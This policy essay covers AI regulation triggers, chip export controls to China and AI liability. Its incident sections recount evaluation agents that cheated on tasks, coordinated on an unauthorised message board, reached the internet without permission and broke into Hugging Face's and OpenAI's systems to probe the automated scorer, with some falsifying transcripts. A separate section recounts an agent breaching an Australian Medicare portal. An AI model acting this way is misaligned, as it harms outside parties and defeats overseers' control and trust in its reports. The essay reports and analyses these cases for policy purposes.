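California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a similar report by the time a developer "deploys" a model, which also means making it available to a third party. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count.

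Both states also have some rules for internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls them the most explicit attempts to address internal use among the frameworks it compares. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. However, the New York law does not define "extensively" or require a report to the state before internal use begins.

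The EU AI Act mainly covers systems and models that a provider places on the EU market or puts into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment, and treats the question as open. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says the Act suggests that a company using an AI system internally in the EU has to comply, but that key boundaries remain untested. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds monitoring after a model reaches the market, which helps with changes made after that point but not with use before it.

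### Models change after release

Developers often release a model in stages, first to outside testers, then to a few customers and finally to everyone. Under the New York law, the report is due when the first customers get access. Opening the model to millions more people does not clearly require another report unless the developer has substantially modified it.

Each large developer also sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Suppose a developer compares each version of a model only with the previous one, and publishes a new report if the score on a hacking test has risen by at least 10 points. Five updates that each added 4 points would raise the score by 20 without triggering a report.

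A model can even become more capable while its weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main types:

- **Inference gain** comes from inference scaling. With a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own answers, a small Qwen3 model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
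- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have. For example, a government could give a model classified data on undisclosed software flaws.

Systems gains are a particular problem for a single test at release, because they are often cheap and anyone can copy a published method. Asset gains are available to far fewer people, but developers have little chance of measuring them. Goemans and colleagues also consider models that keep learning while in use. The weights of such models would change continually, so there would be no fixed version to test. Most current language models do not work this way.

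One objection is that the underlying model still limits what better software or more inference can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as widely available models improve. The objection is a good reason to keep the release test, but it does not make an old result reliable after users have found better ways to run the model.

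### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's first account, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), described a "pre-release" model. Unlike a pre-release model, a model meant only for research might never have faced a release test.

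| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation. It later rebuilds the service, which deletes the agents' message board. |
| 8 July | With cybersecurity evaluations running again, agents set up a new message board. |
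| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login details and break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems and gain full control of a computing cluster. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible. |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity. It connects them to the attack and discloses its role. |

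An agent here is a copy of a model working on its own task. The evaluation measured how well agents could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

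Many of these agents had tasks with no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer did not check how they had found their answers.

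Some agents refused to take part, and their written reasoning described the attack as unethical. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised but continued. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The models had fewer safeguards inside OpenAI than its customers' models have. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says that the system it had in late August for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By then OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks, so the system it had in July might have done worse.

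Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. This account rests on OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

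A duty to test before release could not have prevented this attack, because the attack began during a test. A law that requires tests of dangerous capabilities therefore also needs rules for containing models while they are tested. Testing the agents separately might not have revealed the danger either. METR found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, and Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluating a model in isolation cannot capture such effects.

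### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered it?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a company to restrict or shut down a system.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Their announcement cited the breach as an example of the risks they wanted to address, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). But the draft is dated 13 July, before the breach was public, and does not appear to cover the breach.

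Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons the bill may not cover the attack. The bill applies to systems a company offers to third parties, and the main model in the attack was unreleased. A covered incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside an evaluation. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

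Government lawyers could dispute both points. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a research-only model. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the lawyers could argue that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define.

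Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, so it might be able to extend the bill to unreleased models. It could not change the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to change the testing exclusion. The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and might do so less if they had to report it every time they succeeded. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

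New York's exclusion is narrower. The incidents developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was about exploiting software, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A similar incident after the law takes effect in January 2027 might therefore have to be reported, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

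Wider coverage would not have stopped the attack in July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the main attack, so the department would not have known which company's agents to order shut down. As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

### The case for keeping release as the trigger

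A release is usually public, so a regulator can see whether a developer has published the required report. Internal use often grows gradually, and an outsider cannot easily tell when it has become extensive. A duty at release is therefore easier to enforce than one triggered by extensive internal use, and it gives companies a clear deadline.

Release is also when most exposure begins. Before release, mainly the company's employees use a model. Afterwards, perhaps millions of people do, and some of them will try to misuse it. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. The Hugging Face incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but we can infer little from one case about how often this will happen.

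Developers also have to run a model to find out what it can do, so a law that treated the first internal run as a release would require test results before developers could start testing. It makes sense, then, to keep the testing duty at release and add lighter duties before extensive internal use and after important changes.

### Signposts

Regulators could track the interval between a model's first internal use and its release. A longer interval gives a model more time to cause harm before a release test is due. An average of these intervals would leave out research models with no release date, so developers should also report how long they have been using each unreleased model. Very short intervals could also be a warning sign, because the developer may have rushed its tests.

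The share of serious incidents that involve unreleased models would be a more direct signpost. New York law requires companies to state in incident reports whether an incident was associated with internal use, and the state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2028. The share could appear too low if the law excludes incidents during testing or if companies fail to notice them. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those details would make it easier to count incidents consistently.

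### Hedges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators could require one before a developer continues training past a set point, which would cover even models the developer never releases. OpenAI did something similar after the incident, holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company says its response caused significant cost and delays. A safety case also depends on tests that may miss the danger.

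Reports on internal use would be more useful if they came before a risky change. About two months passed between the agents' first message in May and the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive too late. A developer could notify the regulator before giving an unreleased model new tools or internet access. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require similar monitoring from other developers.

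Developers could also repeat their tests after material changes, comparing each new version with the last one they fully tested. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching benchmark leaderboards and public forums for new ways to improve a model, then reassessing models already in use. If a new test reveals a danger, a developer can restrict a model it runs for customers, but it can do little more than warn people about an open-weight model.

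## Do export controls buy a lead that lasts?

A law that requires American developers to test their models does not bind developers in China. If Chinese companies could soon build anything that American ones can, strict American rules might delay a dangerous capability without preventing it. Export controls are meant to give the United States a lead by denying China advanced chips, but the lead has to last long enough for the United States to use it.

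### What the lead is for

How long a lead needs to last depends on what the government wants to do with it. Armed forces usually take years to buy new systems and train people to use them, so having a slightly better model for a few months would rarely change the military balance. Cyberattacks are an exception, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it works. For most other military purposes, the number of AI systems a country can run at once, which depends on its total compute, probably matters more than a short lead in model quality.

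A lead can also give a government bargaining power. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous models, but China would probably accept only if it expected to need American chips for years. It would have little reason to make concessions for chips it expected to produce itself within a year.

Even a much shorter lead could benefit safety work. Developers that were six months ahead could spend three of those months on extra testing and still be ahead. They would have to slow down together, though, because an American company that paused alone might lose its place to a domestic competitor long before a Chinese one caught up.

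### Chips, compute and capability

Independent analysts, including Epoch AI, generally estimate that China's best AI chips are three to five years behind American designs, according to Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*. The same article puts Chinese models only a few months behind. Models can lag less than chips because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or obtaining foreign ones.

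We can express a lead in total compute as a lead in time. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of G each year, and a rival has 1/R as much compute as the leader. The rival then has as much as the leader had log R / log G years earlier. If G is 5 and the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, the lead is 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

The rival's models would be less than 17 months behind, because it trains them with today's methods. If both sides have the same methods, and these divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, the lag in capability is

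log R / log (G × g) years

The table uses G = 5 and two of the published estimates of g.

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Lag in compute | Lag in capability, g = 3 | Lag in capability, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| One tenth | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| One thirtieth | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |

Measured gaps are mostly at the lower end of this range. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

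These figures measure different things. The open-weight lag differs from China's lag, because American companies also release open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. The British figures cover one kind of skill, and a model can be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in biology. The true lead could also be longer than either figure, because American companies have unreleased models, and because developers that are behind may tune their models to well-known tests.

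A gap of a few months therefore doesn't show that export controls have failed to limit China's compute. With g at 10, a rival with a tenth of the compute would be about seven months behind. But it would be able to run far fewer copies of its model than the leader, and comparing test scores wouldn't show that difference.

### Catching up without more chips

Chip controls don't stop Chinese developers from finding more efficient methods, reading about them in published research, or distilling a rival's model. Only the company running that model can limit distillation. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, since the new model learns mainly what the rival's model can already do.

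American companies also give up the lead a model gives them when they publish its weights. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models. Supporting open weights while restricting chips is consistent if a government mainly wants a lead in total compute, but it makes much less sense if the government wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from China.

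### US chip policy from 2022 to 2026

Washington has changed its mind several times about which chips China may buy.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules to cover chips designed to fall just below the earlier limits. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the limits. |
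| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again. |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing H200 applications case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them. |
| November 2026 | The department restricts remote access to chips abroad. Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips to China. |

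Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 reversal. Allowing H200 sales is a bigger concession, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists three conditions on the H200 sales: Nvidia could send China no more than half the number of chips it shipped to American customers for domestic use, an outside US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on them.

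By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each of Tencent's chips were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. They would also provide about 200 times as much computing power as the department's remote-access rule later allowed a foreign data centre to rent out without a licence.

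None of these chips had shipped by May, and Beijing then kept many of them out. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. Those sales can cover only a small part of the Hong Kong stock, because dividing them across all 600,000 chips would give $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200.

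On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. The company made the decision itself, gave no reason, and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect US policy on the H200 to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

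The halt still appeared to be in force in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, written after Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December, describes the halt and mentions no resumption. But it could end quickly. Nvidia announced it during the 11 days when Huang was out of his job, and after returning he told Congress that America is stronger when its companies can compete in China.

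Congress may make some restrictions harder to reverse. Eastland reports that its leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would further restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

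The 18-month ban would not cover the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. But The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the AI Overwatch Act would also let Congress block individual licences.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips passed to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips.

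Smuggling matters less than renting if a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is right. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports the institute's estimate that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling. If the United States fully closed both routes, China would lose about 40% of that compute. With G at 5, the loss would put China almost four months further behind in compute and, with g at 3, just over two months further behind in capability. Ending smuggling alone would add only about two weeks to the compute lag.

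This calculation assumes that China would not replace what it lost. It also uses a national average, which could hide a large effect on one company. A developer that received most of the smuggled chips might depend on them for its next model.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, shows how slow enforcement can be. US authorities began investigating it in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, but the Commerce Department did not add it to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. If G is 5, frontier training compute grows 25-fold in two years. A penalty this late may discourage other companies, but it cannot undo the help that any diverted chips have already given. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed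 denies wrongdoing.

Licensed sales also need enforcement. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a university with close ties to China's military bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested, through Nvidia, edits to the proposed licence conditions. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any.

Published model weights may offer another way to detect the use of restricted chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns would be technical evidence for similar claims that US officials had made about the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

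Even if the patterns are reliable, they can't show where the chips were or how many the developers used. A Chinese company could have trained on rented Blackwells in Malaysia before November 2026 without anyone smuggling a chip. To be confident of the finding, researchers would also need to rule out other causes of the patterns, such as software that processed the weights after training. The method also doesn't work on closed models.

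### Do the controls help or hurt the lead?

Supporters of export controls can reasonably expect them to take time to have much effect, because chips that China bought before a ban keep working and a developer can train with them for years. But the leader's cluster keeps growing. If G were 5, a cluster as large as the leader's today would be a fifth of the size of the leader's next year, and a twenty-fifth the year after.

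The effect can also compound. Suppose China starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and triples it each year, while the leader's grows fivefold. China would then fall almost four months further behind in compute each year, or just over two months in capability at g = 3. Judging the controls by the gap in their first year or two would therefore be a mistake, although this argument weakens the longer the measured gap fails to grow.

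The main objection is that controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own. Huang argues that selling to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a chance to win those customers. The Business Times calls this the strongest argument against stricter controls, because a protected home market would let Huawei produce more chips and improve them.

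Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2026 that China will develop its own chips in any case. He expects this to take many years and thinks selling China American chips gives it a boost in the meantime. Both men have a financial interest in the outcome, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Huang's company sells the chips.

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support Amodei on one point, because Washington can't gain much leverage from Chinese dependence if Beijing itself limits purchases to promote domestic processors. But Beijing may have restricted purchases partly because American supply is unreliable. A Chinese company that saw H20 sales stop and restart within three months, and H200 shipments stop within a year of approval, has good reason to choose a slower chip from Huawei. Repeated rule changes may therefore encourage the development of Chinese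 chips more than steady sales or a steady ban would.

The effect of keeping Nvidia out depends largely on what limits Huawei's production. A ban gives Huawei customers immediately if its factories have spare capacity. If they already sell every chip they can make, Huawei gains few extra sales in the short term, though the ban may attract investment. Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep production low, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that they were crucial to America's lead. The November rule also requires foreign chip factories to get a licence before transferring advanced chips designed by companies the United States has not approved, according to Holland & Knight. This should make it harder for Chinese designers to avoid the limits on domestic factories by having their chips made abroad.

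China can also retaliate. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce and recently extended the suspension to January 2027. Zhao Minghao, a Chinese scholar of US relations quoted in Hindustan Times, says China could escalate again if the next US chip restrictions go further.

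The controls probably reduce China's compute, and steady controls look better than erratic ones. The evidence for a long lead in model capability is much weaker. A gap of four to seven months could give developers time for extra safety work, but it is too short for most military purposes and a doubtful basis for a long negotiation.

### Signposts

The output of Chinese AI chips would show how quickly China is replacing foreign ones. It depends on the number of silicon wafers factories process and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. A factory that raised its yield from 20% to 60% would triple its output with the same machines. Chinese companies have little reason to publish these numbers, so analysts may have to infer them from equipment purchases and product teardowns. Beijing's import policy is a rougher indicator. If Beijing suddenly welcomed H200 imports, domestic factories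 might be falling short of demand.

Researchers should also measure the gap between American and Chinese models on the same private test over successive releases. If the controls compound as in the example, the gap should grow by about two months a year. A gap that stayed at four months for three years would suggest that China was getting enough compute or making up for the shortage in other ways. Tighter chip controls would not help, though, if Chinese developers were keeping up mainly by learning from American models' outputs.

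Chinese companies' reports of compute shortages are easier to find but harder to trust, because a company may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or hide one from investors. Tencent's president said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", which is still useful evidence that renting compute mattered. Delayed models, limits on customers' use and rising prices for computing power would be more convincing evidence of a shortage.

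### Hedges

Some safety measures are worthwhile even if China is level with the United States. Containing models during tests, for example, protects the public whichever country is ahead. But if supporters of a pause in frontier development would accept one only while America leads, they would need to decide in advance what to do if the lead disappeared. They could, for example, make the pause depend on China pausing too.

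Defences against widely available models would protect people from other attackers as well as the Chinese government. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, defenders have about four months to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model. A software company can often fix a flaw in that time, but hospitals and small businesses may take longer to install the fix.

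Talks with China are a hedge because the two governments could agree on precautions even if neither had a lead. At their November summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. They met three days after the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, which China said violated the trade truce. The new rule had not ended the talks, but the promises were too vague to substitute for a lead.

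## Can liability work if harm cannot be traced or paid for?

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody in government has to know which safeguards those are. This works only if four things are true:

- Someone can trace the harm to a particular model and its developer.
- Courts accept that the developer caused it.
- The developer can pay.
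- There are still victims to sue and courts to hear them.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this weakens the company's incentive to be careful, as well as leaving victims without full compensation. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have.

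Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so society should want the developer to buy it. The developer's own gain, before paying for the safeguard, is

chance of being traced × reduction in risk × the smaller of its assets and the harm

If harm were certain to be traced, a developer with $2 billion in assets would gain 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million a year, from a safeguard that costs $200 million a year, so it would not adopt the safeguard. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer has more than $40 billion. If victims could trace the harm only 30% of the time, even a developer able to pay the full $100 billion would gain only $150 million a year and would decline too.

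These figures assume strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that bought the safeguard would owe nothing, even if the harm occurred. A developer that didn't buy it but could pay in full would expect to lose 30% × 1% × $100 billion, or $300 million a year.

| Developer | Chance of being traced | Rule | Yearly gain | Buys the safeguard? |
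|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $100 billion | 100% | Strict | $500 million | Yes |
| Has $2 billion | 100% | Strict | $10 million | No |
| Can pay $100 billion | 30% | Strict | $150 million | No |
| Can pay $100 billion | 30% | Negligence | $300 million | Yes |
| Has $2 billion | 100% | Negligence | $20 million | No |

Shavell proves that a negligence rule can get companies to take efficient care even when they are too poor to respond properly to strict liability. But the court has to recognise afterwards that a missing safeguard was worth buying, which may be difficult when engineers disagree about what reasonable care requires. A negligence rule also does less than strict liability to discourage companies from taking on dangerous activities, because a careful company doesn't pay for the harm it still causes.

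### Tracing harm to a model

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who are never caught from those who cannot pay, because earlier writers often used the same terms for both. The distinction matters for AI because a developer's wealth doesn't help victims who don't know whom to sue.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach,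 by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems missed the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered investigators to find out why. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have discovered the breach, let alone that an AI agent was responsible. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that such notifications were at their discretion. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

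The government described the impact as relatively small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. A more destructive attack would probably be easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to trace. Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, but it did not know which model was responsible.

The Medicare case also shows that a developer with good records can reconstruct an incident months later. We cannot infer from it what share of incidents developers trace, because the public never hears about untraced incidents. The share is probably lower for open-weight models, which their developers cannot monitor.

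### What counts as causing harm

A court may accept that a model contributed to a death and still decide that the user's own choice, or a criminal's, was the legal cause. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, blaming its chatbot for her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so Garcia never had to prove causation at trial.

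Section 230, a US provision from 1996, largely shields internet companies from liability for what users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites a Moody's report suggesting that it may protect AI companies less, because they materially contribute to the content. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, although the plaintiff still has to prove causation.

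Recent bills in Congress would variously expand and limit liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published technical details about those products.

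The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company or government agency whose systems an AI agent had damaged.

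### Are the largest developers rich enough?

The developers most likely to build dangerous models now have far more than $2 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says commercial insurers could cover a claim of up to about $20 billion. He thinks it extremely unlikely that these developers would be unable to pay a claim of that size, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in July 2025.

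Trout was more doubtful about startups such as Anthropic, whose main assets were staff and know-how that would be hard to sell in a bankruptcy. He put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, a figure that soon became outdated. Its share offering in late 2026 could be the largest ever, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A high valuation strengthens the incentive to be careful, even if a court could not seize most of that value, because shareholders would lose their investment in a bankruptcy.

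This is a good answer to Shavell for harms up to tens of billions of dollars, but it assumes that executives judge the risk correctly. If they believed the 1% chance in the example was 0.1%, the safeguard would appear to save only $50 million a year, and they would reject it no matter how rich the company was. Trout thinks other distortions, such as overconfidence and the race for market share, matter more in this industry than a shortage of assets.

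Some harms would exceed any company's assets. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system killing a million people. An engineered pandemic could cause that many deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, damages would total $10 trillion, while Trout estimates that all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Weil points out that once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to keep the harm from getting worse. Nobody could sue after human extinction or a collapse that destroyed the courts.

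### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay for harm beyond a developer's own assets, but in Shavell's model a poorly funded company may not want it. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, while the developer with $2 billion would expect to lose only $20 million a year without insurance. The other 98% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

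Larger companies do want insurance, but cannot get enough. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re's policy for AI model errors is capped at $50 million, while specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. These insurers have an interest in making the gap sound large. But Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

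Insurers are removing coverage for AI harm from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, published forms that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* also describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

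These exclusions mostly affect everyday losses, such as when a faulty medical transcript leads to the wrong prescription. They matter less for catastrophes, because Trout finds it almost certain that existing policies already exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil accepts that compensation would be impossible after most of the worst outcomes. He wants courts to charge developers for those risks earlier, through punitive damages, which are paid on top of the victim's compensation. Courts would award them when a model caused a smaller harm closely related to an uninsurable risk. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly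 equal to the harm they expect to cause.

For example, suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If related smaller incidents happen once every five years on average, punitive damages of $5 billion per incident would make the developer's expected payments match the expected harm. If they happen once every 50 years, each award would have to be $50 billion. Rarer incidents require larger awards, which the developer may be unable to pay, so the judgment-proof problem can return.

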